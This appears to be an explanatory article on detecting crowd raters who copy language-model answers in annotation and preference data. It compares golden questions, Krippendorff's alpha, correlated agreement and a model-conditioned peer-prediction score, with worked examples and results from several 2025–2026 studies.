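A known-answer item, or golden question, looks like any other item, but the buyer already has an answer they trust. *HPSv3* (2025), which collected preferences between images, required raters to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs before they could start. This test keeps out guessers, who would pass about 0.6% of the time, but it can favor someone copying a model over an honest rater. If an honest rater matched the artists on 80% of pairs and a model matched them on 90%, the honest rater would pass 63% of the time and someone copying the model would pass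 96% of the time.

Text comparisons seldom have one correct answer, so the buyer needs test items on which nearly everyone agrees. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) selects the items on which a reward model is most certain. On the tenth of items where the model was most certain, its choices matched people's more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets checked. In an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, questions chosen this way separated careful raters from careless ones better than obvious tests such as "Please select the first option".

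This method catches careless raters well, but it selects the items that a capable model easily gets right. Liu and colleagues assume that a rater who makes no effort chooses at random, which described lazy raters better before chatbots. To catch raters who copy a model's answers, a buyer would need items that people reliably agree on and models get wrong. Such items are harder to find, and a new model may get them right.

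### Agreement between raters

Buyers can also compare raters with one another, which requires no known answers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, three to five people scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three scores closest to each other and discarded the pair if even those differed too much. They banned raters from using language models and asked for a sentence or two explaining each choice, which gives a buyer some text to inspect.

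Keeping the closest scores removes careless outliers, but it can also favour raters who copy a model. Suppose three honest raters give −2, −1 and 1, and two others copy a model that gives 2. The honest raters' average is about −0.7, a slight preference for the first answer. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records a clear preference for the second.

A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

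α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used alpha to compare 13 models with people on 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text concerned taxes. The three researchers labelled 100 texts per task themselves, without discussing them. On the seven tasks where they agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, their average alpha was only 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

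The 165 crowd workers in the study agreed with the authors less than the models did. A buyer who ranked workers on such tasks by their agreement with careful people could therefore rank someone who copied a good model above many honest workers. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders for this kind of work. That conclusion is reasonable when the job is to apply written rules, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to know what people prefer.

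### Removing what the model already supplies

Peer prediction also scores raters against one another. Counting agreements alone would reward laziness. If only 5% of comments are toxic, a rater who always clicks "not toxic" without reading agrees with accurate raters 95% of the time. An established peer prediction method called correlated agreement corrects for this by taking how often two raters' answers match on the same item and subtracting how often they match on different items. The lazy rater's answers match equally often in both cases, so the score is zero.

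Correlated agreement still rewards people who copy the same chatbot, because their answers rise and fall together from item to item. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, address this by scoring only the information that raters share beyond what a model's answer already supplies. The buyer needs several people's labels for each item and a record of who gave which label. The buyer also runs a model on some or all of the items, then takes three steps:

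1. Group the items by the model's label.
2. Within each group, measure how often two raters agree on the same item, and subtract how often they would agree on different items.
3. Average the results, giving larger groups more weight, and repeat with other raters.

Suppose a model judges 20 pairs of answers and prefers A on ten and B on ten. Two honest raters, Nina and Omar, judge the same pairs. In the group where the model chose A, each of them chooses A seven times, and they both choose A on six items. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items. The actual figure is 60%, so their labels vary together by:

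0.60 − (0.70 × 0.70) = 0.11

In the group where the model chose B, each chooses A four times, and three of those choices are on the same items. The result is 0.30 − (0.40 × 0.40) = 0.14, and the average for the two groups is 0.125.

If someone who copies the model replaces Omar, the copier always chooses A in the first group. Both raters then choose A on exactly the seven items where Nina does, so the result is 0.70 − (0.70 × 1) = 0. In the second group the copier never chooses A, so the result is again zero.

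| Pair of raters | Items on which they agree | Shared variation, all items together | Shared variation within the model's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina and Omar | 80% | 0.148 | 0.125 |
| Nina and a copier | 65% | 0.075 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 0.250 | 0 |

Both of the simpler measures rank the two copiers first. Grouping the items by the model's label removes their advantage, because their labels never vary within a group. Nina and Omar score well because they tend to disagree with the model on the same items, which suggests both noticed something in the answers that the model missed.

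The example simplifies the published score, which uses randomly chosen peers and comparison items. For scales with more than two options, the published score is also based on which labels tend to occur together in the data, so "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" may count as agreement. In practice, the copier and the buyer run the model separately and can get different answers, so a copier's score may not be exactly zero.

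### When effort earns more than copying

The theory uses a more general measure of what two sets of labels, X and Y, share once the buyer knows the model's label Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(z) Σ |P(x, y | z) − P(x | z) × P(y | z)|

The inner sum adds up, for every combination of labels, the gap between how often it occurs and how often it would occur by chance. The outer sum averages the groups. Let H₁ and H₂ be two honest raters' labels, and M₁ and M₂ the labels they would get by copying. Zhang and colleagues prove that honest work has a higher expected score than copying or guessing if:

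I(H₁; H₂ | Z) > the larger of I(M₁; M₂ | Z) and I(M₁; H₂ | Z)

The proof requires two honest people's labels to have more in common, beyond what the buyer's model accounts for, than the labels of two copiers or of a copier and an honest person. It also requires the buyer to know which labels count as agreement.

This result covers people who copy or guess on some or all items. The paper's main theorem also covers people who form an opinion and then blend it with a model's. It assumes that the buyer's model label accounts almost completely for any link between copied labels and the truth, and between one person's copied labels and another's. If it does, no strategy can beat honest work by more than:

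(ε + ε₁ + ε₂)*k*² + (ε₁ + ε₂)*k*³

Here *k* is the number of possible labels, and the ε terms measure how far the two assumptions fail. The guarantee weakens quickly. With two labels and failures of one percentage point each, cheating could gain up to 0.28, more than the 0.16 to 0.19 that honest raters shared in the researchers' data on hateful comments. With five labels the limit would be 3.25, which is above the measure's maximum. Zhang and colleagues also found that the two assumptions generally did not hold in their data, so the theorem offers little protection against blending.

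When the buyer and the copiers used the same model, the weaker condition held in every case except GPT-4 on preference data, where copiers shared 0.256 and honest people shared 0.225. This exception is serious because GPT-4 was the most capable model tested and developers use preference data for RLHF.

### Tests with simulated cheats

Zhang and colleagues could not tell who had cheated in real data, so they took two existing datasets, treated everyone in them as honest and replaced some people's labels. In one dataset, MTurk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, Prolific raters had compared 10,461 pairs of model answers on a five-point scale, with four raters per pair.

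The researchers simulated three kinds of cheat. Some copied one of five models, some guessed, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the raters. The table shows how well each method separated honest raters from cheats in the preference data, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Dawid–Skene method, a standard alternative, alternates between estimating the likely true answers from the raters' reliability and estimating the raters' reliability from those answers.

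| Model copied | Simple agreement | Dawid–Skene | Score conditioned on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The new score clearly outperformed the older method only when the cheats copied GPT-4. Weaker models' choices differed enough from people's that the older method could spot raters who copied them as outliers. GPT-4's choices looked more like good work. In the worst tenth of trials with GPT-4, the older method's AUROC was 0.41 or lower, so it ranked cheats above honest raters more often than not. The new score's AUROC was 0.77 or lower in its worst tenth.

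On the social media comments, the new score beat ordinary correlated agreement by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cheaters copied GPT-4. But a buyer doesn't have to run the model on every item. Having it label half of them was enough to beat correlated agreement in all but one of the combinations tested.

These results cover all three kinds of cheat together, so they don't show how well the score detects copiers alone. The models are also old. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models greatly outperform people, what raters share beyond the model's answer may be mistakes, and the score would reward those mistakes.

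### Where the score fails

The buyer seldom knows which model a rater copied from. When the buyer used a different model, the copied labels often still had a lot in common with honest raters' labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest running several models, scoring each rater against every one and keeping the lowest score. This worked well in their test, but the cheats used only two models, and the buyer had run both.

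They also argue that copying matters less if every cheat uses a different model, because the cheats then look like unrelated outliers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides evidence against this. Nine models from seven developers shared so many errors that together they gave only about as much information as two independent votes, including on a test of preferences between answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. This similarity has one benefit for the buyer, since running one model also removes some of what copiers took from other models.

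**A shared source.** Suppose two raters copy a model that the buyer has not run, and that model chooses B on three of the ten items where the buyer's model chose A. Their labels match perfectly, so they score 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 in that group, almost twice as much as Nina and Omar. Raters who share a list of answers in a group chat would gain too, even if a person wrote the list. The gain is small when cheats are rare, because they are usually paired with honest raters. A buyer can also look for raters whose answers match almost perfectly.

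A rater who sincerely agrees with the model on every item gives the same labels as a copier and also scores zero. Such complete agreement is most likely when the items are easy. The score also works poorly for projects that openly show raters a model's suggestions, since Schroeder and colleagues found that people move towards suggestions they can see.

**Minority judgements.** If Nina likes short answers and most other raters like long ones, she may disagree with the model on items where nobody else does. Suppose in the first group she chooses B three times, as Omar does, but never on the same item as him. Her score is then 0.40 − 0.49 = −0.09, lower than a copier's.

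Such differences are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, the dataset behind the preference test above. In MultiPref and a second dataset, factors such as length, complexity or an unclear question influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements. Removing low scorers could therefore make the data look more human by this measure while excluding some people with unusual tastes.

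When two workers share few items, they can easily agree by chance. Nina and Omar's result in the first group depends on both choosing B on the same two items. If each had chosen B on three items at random, there would have been an 18% chance of both choosing B on at least two of the same items. With 100 items and the same proportions, such a large overlap would almost never happen by chance. Workers in the comments dataset labelled 73 comments each on average, but any two of them may have shared only a few.

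### Hiding a machine among human raters

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could replace a person without changing how well a group agreed. The researchers used 100 film ratings and 100 judgements of political statements, each item labelled by several people. They replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and recalculated alpha. The model passed if the change was reliably smaller than a margin based on the difference between two groups of people.

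| | Film ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Model passed | Yes (p = 0.004) | No (p = 0.155) |

He and colleagues conclude that models can stand in for people more easily on matters of taste than on matters of fact. The first result is reasonable evidence that replacing one film rater with this model leaves the group's agreement almost unchanged. The second is much less informative, because failing the test means only that the researchers could not show the model was equivalent to people. It does not show that the model was different, and alpha was almost the same with the model as with people alone. Random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, less than a quarter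 of the test's margin, so even a pass would have been weak evidence of equivalence on these data.

People agreed only weakly in both groups, which makes a machine rater harder to detect. One rater among 19 or 43 also has little effect on the total, though replacing ten of them might change it visibly. Passing this test also doesn't show that the model would pass others, such as the score that groups items by a model's labels.

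A pass also doesn't show how the rater arrived at a label. The people were rating films for themselves, while GPT-4o mini was prompted to act as "an average movie watcher". Its ratings fitted the group's even though it hadn't watched anything, so they might help predict an average rating but are not evidence of what any viewer thought.

### What a buyer can do with a low score

A low score is a reason to investigate a rater, but it is too weak to justify dismissing anyone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters are cheating and the score has an AUROC of 0.85. If the scores of honest and dishonest raters follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 5% of honest raters would catch about 43 cheaters and flag 45 honest people.

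The buyer should first check how many of the rater's items other people also rated, and whether the instructions were clear. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one confusing task, agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. If many raters score badly on the same items, the problem is more likely to be the question than the raters.

Next, the buyer can collect different evidence about raters who still look suspicious. Session records may help, as may a short live call in which the rater compares new answers and explains the choices. Some of the new items should be ones that people find easy and models get wrong. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that penalising workers on unreliable signals raises ethical problems and loses valid data, so the buyer should pay for the work while checking it and let the rater respond.

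The buyer can also recalculate the results without the low scorers. If that reverses a narrow majority, such as one preferring longer answers, the buyer still doesn't know which result is right, because the low scorers may be cheats or honest people who like long answers. It would then be worth paying for new labels from supervised workers. If the result is the same either way, the buyer can keep the labels and mark them as doubtful.

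Buyers should check a random sample of high scorers in the same way, because some may be copying from a source the buyer has not thought of.
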